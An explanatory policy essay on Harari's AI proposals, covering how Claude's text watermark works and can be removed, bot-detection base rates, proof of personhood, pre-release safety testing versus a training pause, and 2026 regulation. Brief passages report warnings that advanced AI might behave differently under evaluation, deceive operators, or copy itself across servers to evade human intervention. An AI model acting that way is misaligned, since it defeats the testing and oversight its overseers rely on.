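An image can carry a watermark in its pixels, but a text watermark has to be in the choice of words. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains the method, a version of one that Google DeepMind published in 2024. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After "The weather today was cold and", it might continue with "overcast" or "grey", and it normally uses a random number to choose between them. The watermark replaces that number with one calculated from a secret key and the last few words. The text reads the same as before, but anyone with the key can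 repeat the calculation and check whether the words fit it better than chance would explain.

Every's *Claude’s Text Watermark, Explained* (2026) illustrates this with a paragraph of 55 words, eight of which could have been different without changing the meaning. In the watermarked version seven of the eight match the key. In ordinary writing about four would match by luck. If each word has an even chance of matching, seven or more matches will turn up by accident about 3.5% of the time, which is far too often to accuse anyone. In a text ten times as long, with 70 matches out of 80, the odds of an accident are below one in a hundred billion. (These are simplified numbers, since Anthropic hasn't published its exact settings.)

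So the method works best on long texts, while fake humans tend to write short ones. A platform could get round this by pooling everything an account has posted, but rewriting is harder to counter. Each replaced word removes part of the pattern, and Anthropic accepts that a complete rewrite removes all of it. The company adds that the text may then arguably no longer count as AI-generated. That is fair if a person did the rewriting, but a text rewritten by a second, unmarked AI is still AI-generated. The research centre CREATe reports that a developer, Guillaume Meyer, has already released a tool that he says removes Claude's watermark.

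An operator may not need to remove a watermark, because someone who runs an openly available model on their own computer controls the step that picks the words and can leave the watermark out. Article 50 covers complete AI systems released under open-source licences, but the European Commission reads it as not covering a model offered only as a component for others to build on. Passing as human also doesn't require the most advanced systems. Participants in Jones and Bergen's experiment judged LLaMa-3.1-405B, which anyone could download in 2024, to be the human slightly more often than they chose the real person it was paired with.

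Claude's watermark shows how much a willing company can do. Anthropic announced it in August 2026 to comply with Article 50, and applies it worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the watermark to Europe. Anthropic is also one of around 190 signatories to the EU's code of practice on marking AI content. Most recent Claude models carry the watermark, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, though on some older ones it may fail if a developer changes certain settings. The detector is in private preview, open to regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and some others, so an ordinary person who wonders whether a new online friend is an AI can't use it yet. Each company also has its own key, so text that passes Anthropic's detector may still come from another company's model. In August, Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection*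 (2026) reported that OpenAI's marking efforts focused mainly on images and audio.

A more basic problem is that a watermark identifies where words came from, while Harari's rule is about who is speaking. A Finnish pensioner who writes down her own views and has Claude translate them into English will post watermarked text, since Claude chose every English word. A platform that treated the watermark as proof of a bot would silence a real person and miss the operator who used an unmarked model.

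### A million accounts

Platforms can also look for hidden bots by their behaviour, such as when they post and how they reply, but even a very good detector can flag more people than bots. Suppose a platform has 950,000 human accounts and 50,000 bots, and 90% of the bots obey the law and label themselves, leaving 5,000 hidden. A detector that catches 90% of the hidden bots and wrongly flags only 1% of the people would flag 4,500 bots and 9,500 people.

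| | Accounts without a label | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden bots | 5,000 | 4,500 | 500 |
| People | 950,000 | 9,500 | 940,500 |
| Total | 955,000 | 14,000 | 941,000 |

The detector flags 14,000 accounts, and about two thirds of them belong to people. People so outnumber bots that wrongly flagging 1% of them produces more flags than correctly flagging 90% of the bots.

The labelling law makes the proportion worse. If none of the bots had labelled themselves, the same detector would have flagged 45,000 bots and the same 9,500 people, and 83% of its flags would have been correct. With the law, only 32% are correct, because honest operators have labelled their bots and left fewer for the detector to find. For even half its flags to be correct, the detector would have to wrongly flag fewer than about one person in 200. Labels are still worth having, since they have identified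 45,000 bots without wrongly flagging anyone, but a platform should be more careful about punishing flagged accounts once most bots comply.

The assumed error rates are optimistic, at least for detectors that rely on conversation alone. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people and nine AI models judged whether recorded spoken dialogues involved a machine. People were right 73% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 63% of the time, and the nine averaged 45%, with several calling most of the dialogues human. Newer models may well do better, and a platform has other evidence, such as a thousand accounts opened from one address. But a manager facing the prison terms Harari proposes would still be tempted to delete all 14,000 accounts.

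### Verifying people instead

The other way, called proof of personhood, is to let people show that they are human. Harari's suggestion in Montréal that people sign up for social media in person and on paper is the simplest version. In more elaborate schemes, an issuer, such as a government office or a company that scans faces or irises, checks that someone is a real person who has not already registered and gives them a digital credential. When they open an account, cryptography lets the platform confirm that the credential is valid without learning whose it is. The platform also receives a code that is always the same for that person on that site, so nobody can use one credential to open many accounts there.

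The credential is better suited to preventing false consensus than watermarks are, because it limits how many voices one operator can add, regardless of which model a bot uses or how well it writes. But it only limits accounts and can't show who is typing. Its holder can let an AI write every post, or sell the credential to someone who runs bots. Hired humans using false names would pass easily.

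How much privacy people lose depends on who holds which records. The issuer has to see a passport, a face or some other evidence that distinguishes one person from everybody else. If the issuer and the platform can match their records, or a court can force them to, a dissident's anonymous account is no longer anonymous. Good cryptography can prevent the matching, but users have to trust that the issuer has built it properly, and in some countries the issuer would be the government they are criticising. People who have no papers or can't use the scanner may be unable to get a credential. The European Commission suggests that AI agents could prove their identity with the kind of electronic attestations stored in the EU's Digital Identity Wallets. The same wallets could in principle hold an attestation that someone is a person, though this would bring Europe nearer to the checks that worried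 Schliesser.

A platform could limit the damage by asking for proof only from the accounts its detector flags. In the example, 9,500 people would then have to prove they are human, instead of all 950,000. If one in twenty of the 9,500 could not or would not, 475 people would lose their accounts, along with nearly all of the 4,500 flagged bots. The 500 bots the detector missed would stay, and so would any flagged bots whose operators had bought credentials from real people.

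## What would safety checks before release require, and how do they differ from a pause?

Harari's second demand was that governments stop companies from releasing powerful new AI tools before they are safe. In Montreux he wanted the ban to start immediately. In the *Economist* essay, which Econlib quotes, he pointed out that drug companies must test for short-term and long-term side effects, and asked for "an equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration for new technology". The FDA must approve a new medicine before a company can sell it in the United States. Harari also wanted companies to spend 20% of their investment on safety.

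The spending rule would be the easiest part to legislate, because lawmakers wouldn't have to define "safe" first. It would also be easy to evade, because work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more saleable, and a company could count the cost as either safety or product spending. A company could also spend the full 20%, as the law required, and still fail to fix a dangerous model. Bengio and colleagues, whose paper Harari co-authored, ask large companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They estimate that only 1–3% of publications on AI concern safety.

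### How far does the comparison with drugs go?

A company that wants to sell a drug tells the regulator which condition the drug is meant to treat. It gives some patients with that condition a fixed compound at fixed doses, gives others a placebo or an existing treatment, and compares the groups on an outcome chosen in advance, such as survival after five years. The regulator can then judge whether the benefits for that use outweigh the side effects.

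A general AI model has no specified use. People ask the same model to plan lessons, fix code and advise them on a divorce, and its developer can't list every other use. A regulator could avoid this problem by approving particular products. Harari's AI doctor, for instance, would diagnose patients, so an agency could measure its error rate and test it much like a medical device.

The harms Harari feared are harder to test for. A drug trial works because a few thousand people can take a pill while everyone else carries on as before. Harari feared that citizens would stop trusting one another once fake humans were common. Having a thousand volunteers use a chatbot for a month can't show whether that will happen, because the harm appears only when millions of people use the technology, and there is no second society without AI for comparison. Drug trials miss harms of this sort too. The FDA approved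 the opioid OxyContin in 1995 based on evidence of pain relief in patients, but that evidence could not show how mass prescribing would affect American towns.

Harari later made the same point in a public conversation in October 2024, transcribed in the Center for Humane Technology's *Yuval Noah Harari* (2024). Responding to technology companies that say they have tested their products, he asked "how can you test history in a laboratory?" and answered that nobody can. He was criticising the companies, but his argument applies equally to a government agency testing for the same harms.

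### What could a pass mark be?

An agency could set pass marks for narrower dangers. Testers can check whether a model gives a novice real help in making a pathogen, breaks into computer systems, deceives its operators, or denies being an AI when asked. They can run each test many times and count the failures.

The counts would still not rule out rare failures. Suppose testers make 3,000 attempts to extract dangerous instructions and the model refuses every time. If its true failure rate were one in 1,000, this would still happen about 5% of the time, because 0.999 multiplied by itself 3,000 times is about 0.05. At the usual 95% confidence level, the result therefore rules out only failure rates above one in 1,000. A service that received a million such requests a day could pass this test and still fail 1,000 times a day. In general, *n* tests without a failure rule out rates above roughly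 3/*n*, so testers would need about three million attempts without a failure to lower the limit to one in a million.

This calculation assumes that the model behaves in use as it did in the test. Bengio and colleagues warn that advanced systems might behave differently under evaluation, and that later improvements can bring out abilities that the testers missed. They think tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't reliably show that it lacks one. They therefore want developers to carry the burden of proof by submitting a "safety case", a structured argument that identifies the hazards and uses evidence to explain why the risks stay within limits set by the government. Makers of aircraft and medical devices already submit safety cases. As in drug approval, the company has to convince the regulator rather than pass a fixed exam. But the regulator needs experts who can find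 flaws in the argument, and Bengio and colleagues are unsure that governments can recruit them quickly.

Persuasion worried Harari most, and Bengio and colleagues include large-scale persuasion among the abilities that auditors should look for. Researchers can measure how far a model's messages shift opinions, as Gallegos and colleagues did, but there is no obvious point at which a model should fail. A model that is good at explaining why a vaccine is safe will probably also be good at arguing for worse causes, and a limit on persuasiveness would weaken it at both.

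### A virus in the laboratory

In Geneva Harari compared an advanced AI to a dangerous virus. He said a laboratory may keep one as long as it doesn't release it, because "there is a margin of safety there" (quoted in The Sociable). He set the limit at release because of the arms race, but that limit also suits a system of checks, since a company has to build a model before anyone can test it.

The laboratory comparison only works if the model being tested cannot escape. Bengio and colleagues warn that future autonomous systems might copy themselves across servers around the world, as computer worms do, to avoid human intervention. Testing whether a model can break into computer systems could therefore cause harm if the model got out. A government that required such tests would also need rules for containing them, as it has for laboratories that handle viruses, and would then be regulating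 part of development as well as release.

One of Harari's arguments for urgency also counts against regulating AI only at release. He said in Montreux that AI can help to produce more powerful AI. A ban on release would not stop a company from using an unreleased model this way, a thief from copying the model, or the company's own staff from misusing it.

"Release" can also mean running a model on the company's own servers or letting people download it. The company can switch off a model on its own servers if something goes wrong, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Downloads are therefore the closest match to Harari's escaped virus, and a check could reasonably be much stricter for them.

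### Stopping training instead

The Future of Life Institute wanted restrictions to begin earlier, at the training stage. It called for a public and verifiable six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, with a government moratorium if the laboratories didn't agree quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared protocols for making systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute also wanted new regulators, independent audits, watermarking, liability for harm caused by AI, and tracking of large concentrations of computing power.

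The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says that the pause would not affect systems already on the market. It suggests defining the limit as an amount of computation, because most researchers accepted this as a good measure of a model's power.

In the spring of 2023, the pause proposed in the letter would have let OpenAI keep selling GPT-4 to millions of people but not train a more powerful successor. The rule Harari proposed in his speeches would have allowed OpenAI to train that successor privately, as long as it didn't release the model before it was safe.

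Harari supported both positions within about a month and did not explain how they fitted together. One reason may be that he did not write the letter. According to the institute, its staff wrote it in consultation with experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits, while the other signatories "only found out about the letter when asked to sign". His signature is good evidence that he shared the letter's general aim, but weaker evidence that he preferred a limit on training. In October 2024 he called the letter "a PR trick" and said that nobody had really expected everyone to stop.

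The length of the pause was also a problem. The institute argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, but conceded that the governance work would take longer. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, said six months "doesn't really mean very much" and preferred faster research into understanding and guiding the technology. Prakash (2023), in *Microsoft’s chief economist is convinced that A.I. will be ‘used by bad actors’*, also quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who saw no effective way to pause without involving governments.

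The letter had 27,565 signatures by 5 May 2023 and more than 30,000 within a year, but the companies did not pause. Aguirre (2024) wrote for the institute in *The Pause Letter* that they had, if anything, sped up. He was more positive about governments. President Biden had ordered developers to share the results of safety tests with the government, 28 countries had signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and the European Parliament had passed the AI Act. It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused. Aza Raskin, who appeared with Harari in 2024, said that the letter had started the public discussion of AI's risks. The European Commission, however, had proposed the AI Act in 2021, before the letter was written.

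### From releasing AI to building it

In an October 2023 paper, Harari, Bengio and colleagues proposed regulating AI development as well as release. They want outside auditors to have access from the start of a model's development, including the means to inspect its internal workings and train it further. They also say governments should be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems. Strict requirements would take effect automatically when AI reached set milestones and would relax if progress slowed. Small, predictable models would face few hurdles.

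A year later Harari repeated his doubts about rules written ahead of time, and said governments first needed institutions that could see what was happening: "before teeth, we need eyes". He favoured an international body with a very large budget, partly because countries can easily check whether a member has paid its share but can hardly check for a secret weapons laboratory. These remarks are in tension with his earlier call for an FDA, because an agency that approves products before release must decide in advance what counts as safe. The institution he described could still be the first stage of such an agency.

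He also said in 2024 that critics like him were not against developing AI and only wanted companies to "do it more slowly". In October 2025 he went further and supported a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported on 22 October that the Future of Life Institute had organised the statement calling for the ban. The signatories want it to last until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence will be developed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists Harari among the signatories and quotes his view that superintelligence "is completely unnecessary". Harari would rather companies built controllable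 tools that help people now.

This departs from what he said in Geneva, though only for the most powerful systems. It makes sense if the danger is losing control of an AI, which could happen before a company releases it. The condition about public support also goes beyond the comparison with medicines, because the FDA doesn't consider whether the public wants a drug to exist. The signatories treat building superintelligence as a political choice that safety tests alone can't settle.

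### Should governments wait for harm?

Michael Schwarz, Microsoft's chief economist, argued instead that governments should wait to regulate AI until they saw "meaningful harm that is actually happening", and then adopt a rule only if its benefits exceeded its costs. Speaking at a World Economic Forum panel in Geneva on 3 May 2023, he agreed that governments would have to regulate AI and was confident that bad actors would use it to cause real damage. According to another report by The Sociable, he gave the example of driving licences, which governments introduced after dozens of people had died in accidents. He thought that requiring them when there were two cars on the road would have been a big mistake. He asked whether anyone had yet lost even a thousand dollars because of AI.

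The history of drug regulation, Harari's own model, supports Schwarz. The United States began to require proof of safety before a drug went on sale in 1938, the year after the medicine Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than a hundred people. Legislators knew what had gone wrong and could write a law to prevent it from happening again. A government that regulates earlier has to guess what will go wrong, and may forbid useful products while missing the real danger.

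Harari had replied four days earlier in Montreux, saying that a democracy that waits for the chaos will be unable to regulate democratically. Deaths from a poisonous medicine don't stop a legislature from passing a law, but he expected AI to damage the public discussion that lawmaking depends on. That is a good reason not to wait if the damage comes suddenly and can't be undone. The evidence so far points to a gradual loss of trust, which leaves time to respond. His reply is stronger for AI that helps people make pathogens, because the first clear case of harm could be very large. A single successful AI-assisted fraud could also cross Schwarz's thousand-dollar threshold, so the decision to regulate would mostly depend on his comparison of costs and benefits.

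The economist Pierre Lemieux had a different objection. Writing on Econlib in May 2023, he took Harari's fear of manipulation seriously but thought the proposed agency would make matters worse. He compared the proposal with one in a 1932 article by Rexford Tugwell, an adviser to Franklin Roosevelt, who wanted new industries to prove they were desirable before they could begin. Lemieux called it a "tragic illusion" to expect the state to protect people from the robots, because the state could turn them on people who disobeyed. He thought the risk was much lower if individuals, companies and decentralised governments could all share AI freely.

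Harari could answer that the FDA tests drugs without owning them or deciding who takes them, and that leaving AI unregulated doesn't guarantee that people will share it. In 2023 a few large companies led the field, and he was worried about their power as well. Lemieux also doesn't consider that nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once it has been freely shared. But Lemieux's point is strong where the product is speech. An agency gains little control over public debate by deciding whether a model helps people make pathogens, but a great deal by deciding whether it is bad for democracy. Harm to democracy is also what Harari most wanted to prevent.

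### Who can block a release in late 2026?

China came closest to Harari's demand. In April 2023, the month of his *Economist* essay, its internet regulator published the *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*. The draft would have required companies to submit a security assessment before offering any generative AI product to the public. The final measures, published in July 2023, require one only for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. They exempt research and development that a company doesn't offer to the public, which roughly matches Harari's distinction between laboratory work and release.

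Under the *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, the assessment covers the training data, the model and the provider's safety measures. China's rules also require AI-generated content to uphold "core socialist values". The state that checks the product therefore also decides which political opinions it may express, which is close to what Lemieux feared.

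The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. Developers must also reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. They don't need approval before releasing a model, but the European Commission can require them to restrict, withdraw or recall one that poses a serious risk.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety policies and a report with each new model, but no official has to approve the release. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the original version of New York's RAISE Act went further. It barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", and required them to hire an outside auditor every year. The legislature removed both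 provisions in an amendment that the governor signed in March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that a new state office will be able to write further rules under the law.

The law firm Davis Polk notes that New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. It also points to a federal threat to both laws, a December 2025 order by President Trump that provides for possible lawsuits against states over "the most onerous and excessive" AI laws.

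| | Main duty on developers | Power to block a release |
|---|---|---|
| China, since 2023 | Security assessment of services that could influence public opinion | Yes, before launch |
| EU, AI Act | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports for the most capable models | No advance approval, but the Commission can restrict or recall a model |
| California, SB 53 | Published safety policies and model reports; incident reports within 15 days | No |
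| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Published model reports; incident reports within 72 hours | No, after the 2026 amendment |

In the United States, the decision to hold back a model still rests mainly with the company that built it. Bengio and colleagues proposed that, until regulations are complete, large companies make "if-then" commitments, which set out the safety measures they will take if a model is found to have particular dangerous abilities.

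A company could use such a commitment to set its own safety standard and hold back a model that fails it. Bengio and colleagues want independent scrutiny of the commitments, with good reason, because the company would otherwise choose the standard, run the tests and judge the results itself. Even a company that kept its commitment could not stop a competitor from releasing a similar model.
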